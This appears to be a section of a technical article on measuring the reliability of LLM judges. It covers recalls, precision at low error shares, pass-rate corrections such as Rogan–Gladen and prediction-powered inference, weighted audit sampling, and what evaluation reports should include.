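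A judge's explanations can also over-report a type of error. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had language models judge code comments using 26 types of error. The judges often reported missing detail where human experts saw no problem. They did better on errors that are plain from the text, such as a comment that contains runnable code.

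Like Zeng and colleagues, Katzy and colleagues found that experts usually agreed when a judge called a comment correct but often accepted comments the judge called incorrect. Katzy's team advises readers to "interpret metric predictions asymmetrically". That advice is sensible when most outputs are right, but less so when many are wrong. One model's comments were correct 81% of the time in English but 11% in Chinese, where none of the automatic methods was reliable, even for confirming good comments.

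### Getting more out of an uneven judge

A team can start with the one-sided checks described earlier, such as text matching or, for a strict standard, a search for counterexamples, and use the judge only for cases those checks can't settle. Queries that fail to run don't need a judge either. Rules that look for suspicious patterns are less certain, and as with a judge, a larger share of their flags are wrong when errors are rare. For example, MapleDoctor correctly flagged 361 of the BIRD queries that MAC-SQL wrote with GPT-3.5 and wrongly flagged 27. On the easier Spider questions with GPT-4o, it correctly flagged 15 and wrongly flagged 22. The number of false alarms barely changed, but there were far fewer detectable errors.

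A second look at the flags can remove many false alarms. Suppose a second judge with the same recalls grades only the 142 outputs flagged at a 5% error share, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. About 44 flags would remain, and 76% of them would be right, but the number of missed errors would rise from nine to about 17. At Meta, an automated second look cut the number of cases people had to review by about 70%.

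Judges' mistakes overlap, so a second check should differ from the first. In the SynCA audit, removing the preview of the results from the prompt cleared 93 of the 98 false alarms about customer grades, but using that prompt on every query made the judge miss most of the errors. A more selective fix would be to recheck, without the preview, only the flags that cite invalid grades. Finding such a pattern takes little more than reading the explanations for a sample of false alarms.

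None of this finds errors that the judge accepted, so someone also has to read some accepted outputs. A small random sample gives a rough idea of how many errors remain but will rarely find a particular fault. In the 5% example, nine of the 858 accepted outputs are wrong, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about a third of the time.

Sampling each kind of query separately helps find bugs. Before training, Zhang generated 16 solutions per task and looked for tasks where some solutions passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This small audit predicted fairly well which tasks would later produce wrong rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A text-to-SQL team could similarly have an expert or a refuter check a few accepted queries that use window functions, a few with unusual joins and a few from each database. Several errors in one group would suggest that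 the grader is unreliable on that kind of query.

Another way to find missed errors is to have people review the outputs on which judges disagree, as in SynCA's unanimity routing. Liu and colleagues estimate that three judges cost $31 per 1,000 questions, and that human review of the roughly 10% on which the judges disagree adds $15 to $30. These reviewers don't see mistakes that all the judges make, so part of the review budget should go to a random sample of the outputs that all the judges accept.

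## How to report a grader's reliability

To decide which flags to read, a team needs to know the judge's recall on equivalent cases, its recall on inequivalent cases, and the share of errors among the team's own outputs. Papers often publish a single score instead, and most of the usual scores change with the share of errors even when the judge stays the same.

### Choosing a summary score

Zeng and colleagues' judge accepted 89.4% of equivalent pairs and flagged 81.8% of inequivalent ones. With those recalls held fixed, its scores would be:

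| Error share | Accuracy | F1 on "equivalent" | F1 on "inequivalent" | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 89% | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Accuracy barely changes with the error share, but at a 1% share a judge that accepts every output scores 99%, ten points more than this one. F1 depends heavily on which label counts as positive. Kappa drops sharply when nearly all the outputs are equivalent, because chance alone would then produce almost as much agreement as the judge achieves (88% versus 89% at a 1% error share).

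Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, or (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges as Youden's J does. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing a judge that will compare models, because a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between the models. They simulated 100,000 cases, each with three candidate judges and five models to rank. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 61.7% for the judge with the highest F1. The simulation drew each judge's error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidates are usually more alike, so the advantage could be smaller.

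Balanced accuracy is less suitable for choosing a judge to find bugs. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 200 have the fault they are looking for:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 800 | 20 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.60 |

They treat Judge A as the better judge. For a team that reads every flag, the choice depends on V, the loss avoided by finding an error, and C, the cost of reading one output. Judge A is worth 50V − 70C and Judge B is worth 40V − 40C, so Judge A is better if V is more than three times C. If only 1% of outputs contained errors, Judge A would catch an average of 2.5 errors per 1,000 outputs and raise about 25 false alarms, while Judge B would catch two and raise none. Judge A would then be better only if V were more than about 50 times C. Balanced accuracy favours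 Judge A in both cases because it does not depend on the share of outputs that contain errors. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the full counts as well, since a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers and found that many report several measures of agreement. When there are only two labels, five common measures have the same value: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Reporting more than one of these adds no information.

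Cohen's kappa is useful alongside phi because a gap between them shows that the judge and the people use the labels at different rates, though not whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and unless both are zero, the two are equal only when the judge and the people use each label equally often. On the first set in the SynCA audit, kappa was 0.04 and phi works out at 0.08. Kappa is half as large because the judge flagged 79% of the queries, while people found only 18% unfaithful.

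Swapping the numbers of false alarms and missed errors leaves accuracy, F1, kappa and phi unchanged. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 cases, ten of them positive. If the positives are errors, the judge catches five of the ten and raises no false alarms. Another judge, on a sample with five errors, might catch all five and raise five false alarms. Both judges have an accuracy of 95%, an F1 of 0.67, a kappa of 0.64 and a phi of 0.69, even though only the first misses any errors. Youden's J separates these two judges, but it can't separate a judge with recalls of 0.95 and 0.69 from one with 0.69 and 0.95. Only the counts, or both recalls, show whether a judge is more prone to missing errors or raising false alarms.

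Measures of consistency can't replace measures of accuracy. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on different items rise and fall together, may not rank judges by accuracy. Making the same mistakes on related items can raise a judge's alpha.

### Correcting a pass rate

Many teams use a judge to estimate how often a system is right, and report the share of outputs it accepts. This pass rate is biased unless the judge is perfect or its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. If the judge's recalls are known, the same algebra that corrected the approval rates for student feedback removes the bias. Let t be the true share of equivalent outputs, p the pass rate, a the recall on "equivalent" and b the recall on "inequivalent". Then:

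t = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. If Zeng and colleagues' judge at Microsoft accepts 858 of 1,000 outputs, the estimated share of equivalent outputs is (0.858 + 0.818 − 1) / (0.894 + 0.818 − 1), or about 95%. The pass rate of 85.8% is nine points too low because the judge rejects about 101 equivalent outputs and accepts only about nine inequivalent ones. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 63% of outputs are equivalent. The pass rate is too high when fewer are equivalent and too low when more are.

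The recalls themselves come from a calibration set, a group of outputs labelled by both the judge and a trusted source. If it contains m₁ equivalent and m₀ inequivalent outputs, and the judge grades n new ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] / J²

The Microsoft test had 47 equivalent and 11 inequivalent pairs. With 1,000 new outputs, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate, capped at 100%, so it runs from 83% to 100%. Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustment gives 84% to 100%. About 92% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, 6% from the sample of new outputs, and 2% from uncertainty about the missed-error rate. Grading a million outputs instead of 1,000 would therefore leave the margin at almost 12 points.

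Recall on "inequivalent" rests on only 11 pairs, but that matters little here because few of the new outputs are inequivalent. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues recommend calibrating on more equivalent than inequivalent outputs when the pass rate is high. With 200 calibration outputs, an even split would give a margin of 8.6 points in this example, while 190 equivalent and 10 inequivalent outputs would give 6.8. A team measuring how many bugs its judge misses instead needs a calibration set with many errors.

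A team with 200 human labels may not need the judge to estimate the pass rate. If people labelled 200 random outputs and counted the correct ones, the margin of error would be about three points, less than half that of the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly, assuming a large calibration set and unlimited judged outputs. If the judge's recall is the same on correct and incorrect outputs, it must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are correct, and about 96% when 95% are correct.

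Few judges in their tests met this condition. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, none of seven judges met it for any true win rate. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

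When labels are very scarce, the estimated recalls can be very inaccurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled data. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate less variable, and it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods.

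### Using error rates from another model's outputs

Because the correction needs only the judge's recalls, a team can measure them once and reuse them for every model it tests if the judge detects each model's errors equally well. The tests of stronger generators suggest that this condition often fails.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct queries from two systems. It catches 80% of System A's errors but only 40% of System B's, which are subtler:

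| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 85% | 80% |
| Judge's pass rate | 79.5% | 84% |
| Corrected with System A's recalls | 85% | 91% |

System B is five points worse than System A, but its pass rate is 4.5 points higher. Correcting both pass rates with the grader's recalls on System A widens System B's false lead to 6.4 points, because the formula divides the difference in pass rates by J, which is 0.7.

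Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
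|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared recalls | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate recalls | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

When it used the same recalls for both models, the correction made the comparison worse, yet its interval was still well away from zero. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Measuring the recalls separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because J on Gemma's answers was so close to zero.

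Sharing a correction between models isn't safe even when their J values are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's J and the difference between them, with intervals, and using these as warning signs rather than as evidence that a comparison is valid.

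The last row of the table uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from human labels on a sample of the model's own outputs and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the sample:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 200 random outputs and find 94% correct. The judge passes 84% of those 200 but 85.8% of all the outputs, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the true labels. Here it is about 0.28, which raises the estimate from 94% to 94.5%. If the verdicts carried no information, λ would be zero and the estimate would be the human result alone, so this method works better with a poor judge than dividing by J does. The gain can be small. With the Microsoft judge's recalls and a 5% error share,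 adding 1,000 verdicts to 200 human labels would reduce the margin of error only from about 3.0 points to 2.8.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled outputs to be representative of the outputs the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of errors differs between the two sets, whereas Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the judge's recalls are the same in both. For example, suppose half of the labelled outputs are errors, but only 5% of outputs in use are. With the Microsoft judge's recalls and λ set to 1, as in the original version of the method, prediction-powered inference would estimate that 82% of outputs in use are correct, while Rogan–Gladen would give the true figure of 95%. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits a random sample of current outputs, and Rogan–Gladen suits a test set deliberately built to contain many errors,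 provided those errors are about as hard to spot as the ones in use.

Even on Fiedler's biology questions, the prediction-powered estimates correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about nine or ten points. With a judge that weak, it is sensible to make a more modest claim, whatever the method.

### Choosing which outputs to label

People who audit a judge often label only its flags, since that is where they expect to find errors. This measures the precision of the flags but not recall, because it doesn't show how many errors the judge accepted. If the auditors also label a sample of the acceptances, they can estimate recall, as long as the calculation accounts for the share of flags and of acceptances they sampled.

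Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and accepts 9,000. Auditors label 100 random flags and find 40 errors, then label 300 random acceptances and find three:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Labelled outputs | 100 | 300 |
| Errors among the labelled outputs | 40 | 3 |
| Outputs each label represents | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated errors among all outputs | 400 | 90 |

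Recall on "inequivalent" is 400 / 490, or about 0.82. Pooling the labels without weights would overstate it as 40 / 43, or 0.93, because all the missed errors are among the acceptances, which make up 90% of the outputs but only 75% of the labels. Pooling would also understate recall on "equivalent" as 0.83 instead of 0.94. The precision of flags is 40% with or without weights, and an estimated 4.9% of outputs are errors.

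The recall of 0.82 depends heavily on the three errors auditors found in 300 acceptances. That result is compatible with a true error rate of 0.3% to 2.9%, or about 31 to 261 missed errors among all 9,000 acceptances. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93, even if exactly 40% of the flags are right. Labelling more flags would hardly narrow this range, but if auditors labelled 900 acceptances and again found 1% wrong, it would narrow to between 0.70 and 0.89.

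The same weighting works for finer groups. A team that wants extra labels for queries with window functions can sample them more heavily, as long as it records how many outputs each group contains and weights the results by group size. Shen and colleagues group outputs by the judge's stated confidence, estimate the error rates in each group and combine the estimates by group size. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested, mostly when labels were scarce.

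Labels that share a question or a reference query, as the student pairs in SQLEquiQuest do, also carry less information than the same number of independent labels. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and advise drawing whole groups of related verdicts together. SQLEquiQuest has only five such groups, so even this method would give a very rough interval.

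### Three checks of judges

Three papers from 2026 show how much the reporting of a check can affect what readers learn from it.

Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether generated answers matched the correct ones, and kept the matching examples as training data. People checked 57 of its verdicts. The paper reports a "precision" of 96.67% on the negative class and 70.37% on the positive class, with eight false negatives and one false positive. Only one set of counts fits those errors and percentages:

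| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Incorrect answers | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 37 | 57 |

In this table, 96.67% is 29 of 30 and 70.37% is 19 of 27, so both figures are recalls. The precisions are 95% for acceptances and 78% for rejections. If the reported percentages were precisions, the judge would have accepted eight wrong answers and rejected one correct one. The paper's conclusion that the judge's errors mostly discard good examples and let few bad ones into the training data would then be backwards. Publishing the four counts would have made clear which measure the percentages were.

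The same paper's check of another judge is easier to interpret because the paper gives the counts needed to calculate recall. GPT-5 judged whether 2,258 SQL queries from BIRD matched their questions and accepted 1,024 of them. People reviewed 15 acceptances and 15 rejections, and disagreed with two of the acceptances and seven of the rejections. Weighting these results by the total numbers of acceptances and rejections gives a recall of about 0.61 on matching queries and 0.83 on mismatched ones. Both figures are rough because the sample is small.

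*Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* used a much larger sample of 600 verdicts from a judge that compares results. Three experts assessed the verdicts independently and settled each case by consensus. The paper describes the verdicts as "consistent with expert judgments" but gives no rates with that description. If half of the 600 outputs were errors, the sample was large enough to measure a recall of 0.9 to within about 3.5 percentage points on each label. Without the counts, readers learn less from this check than from the check of 30.

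*FlinkEval* documents its judges in more detail. It names all three models and their prompt versions, and reports that the two main judges disagreed on 483 of 3,330 verdicts (14.5%), which a third judge settled. The intervals it gives for its pass rates cover uncertainty from the sampling of questions but not from the judges' mistakes, because the paper has no error rates checked by people. It acknowledges the lack of human checking for one of its two grading standards, the one that accepts any plausible reading of the question.

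That gap matters because changing the judges' prompt shifted the results by more than the margins of the intervals. On fully specified questions, the judges passed 86.8% to 88.0% of GPT-6 Astra's queries with an early prompt and 78.2% to 79.7% of the same queries with the final one. The intervals on the final figures extend only about three points either way. Without human labels, readers can't tell which prompt gave more accurate results.

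### What to report

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) comes closer to a complete report. The study copied correct records of AI agents working with patients' health records and planted one error in each copy, such as a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six judges graded 416 faulty records and the correct ones they came from. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records (interval 51% to 61%). When the planted error did not change that answer, they flagged faulty records no more often than correct ones. When the judges saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged only 7% of the correct records and caught most of the errors.

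Half or more of the records in such a test are faulty, and Ghafouri also examines how the judges perform when fewer are. Even if the judges caught every error, with a false-alarm rate of 7%, about 13% of their flags would be right if 1% of records were faulty, and about 43% if 5% were.

Results for each type of error can reveal a problem that the average hides. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning as well did not improve their overall performance, but it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that combining criteria can also hide problems. If a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one, pooling all the verdicts could give about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. In bug finding, the rare criterion could be the more important one.

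A report should give a separate figure for how often a grader's verdicts change between runs. Ghafouri measured this by having the judges grade a tenth of the cases again. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of language models, GPT-4o mini judged 200 outputs per task ten times each. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

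Reports also need to say what happened to missing, unreadable or undecided verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats these details as part of a judge's reliability, including whether software could read the reply and what it did when it couldn't. The choice can change the score considerably. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, people and a judge each label 100 items "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". Agreement is 71% if the calculation leaves out the 30 items on which either the people or the judge were undecided, 70% if it counts "cannot assess" as "not met", and 60% if it keeps three separate labels.

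The table below lists what readers need in order to interpret a judge's scores, with the Microsoft test as an example:

| What to report | In the Microsoft test |
|---|---|
| All four counts, and any cases left out | 42 and 2 correct and wrong acceptances, 9 and 5 correct and wrong flags; 19 of 77 labelled pairs unaccounted for |
| Which label each score refers to, instead of just "positive" | Separate scores for "equivalent" and "inequivalent" |
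| The error share in the test and in use | 19% in the test; not measured in use |
| Both recalls, with intervals | 0.89 (0.77 to 0.95) on "equivalent"; 0.82 (0.52 to 0.95) on "inequivalent" |
| Precision of flags at the expected error share | About 29% if 5% of outputs are wrong; 7% if 1% are |
| Who or what supplied the reference labels, how reliable they are, and the standard of equivalence | People, with no figure for agreement; unclear whether the standard was strict or weak |
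| Whether the test data were kept apart from the data used for tuning | Not for the later score of 100% |
| The judge's exact version, prompt and number of runs | GPT-4-0314, run three to five times per pair |
| How many verdicts were unstable or unusable, and how they were counted | No figure for stability |
| Results for each type of error, with counts | Only 11 inequivalent pairs, too few to divide by type |
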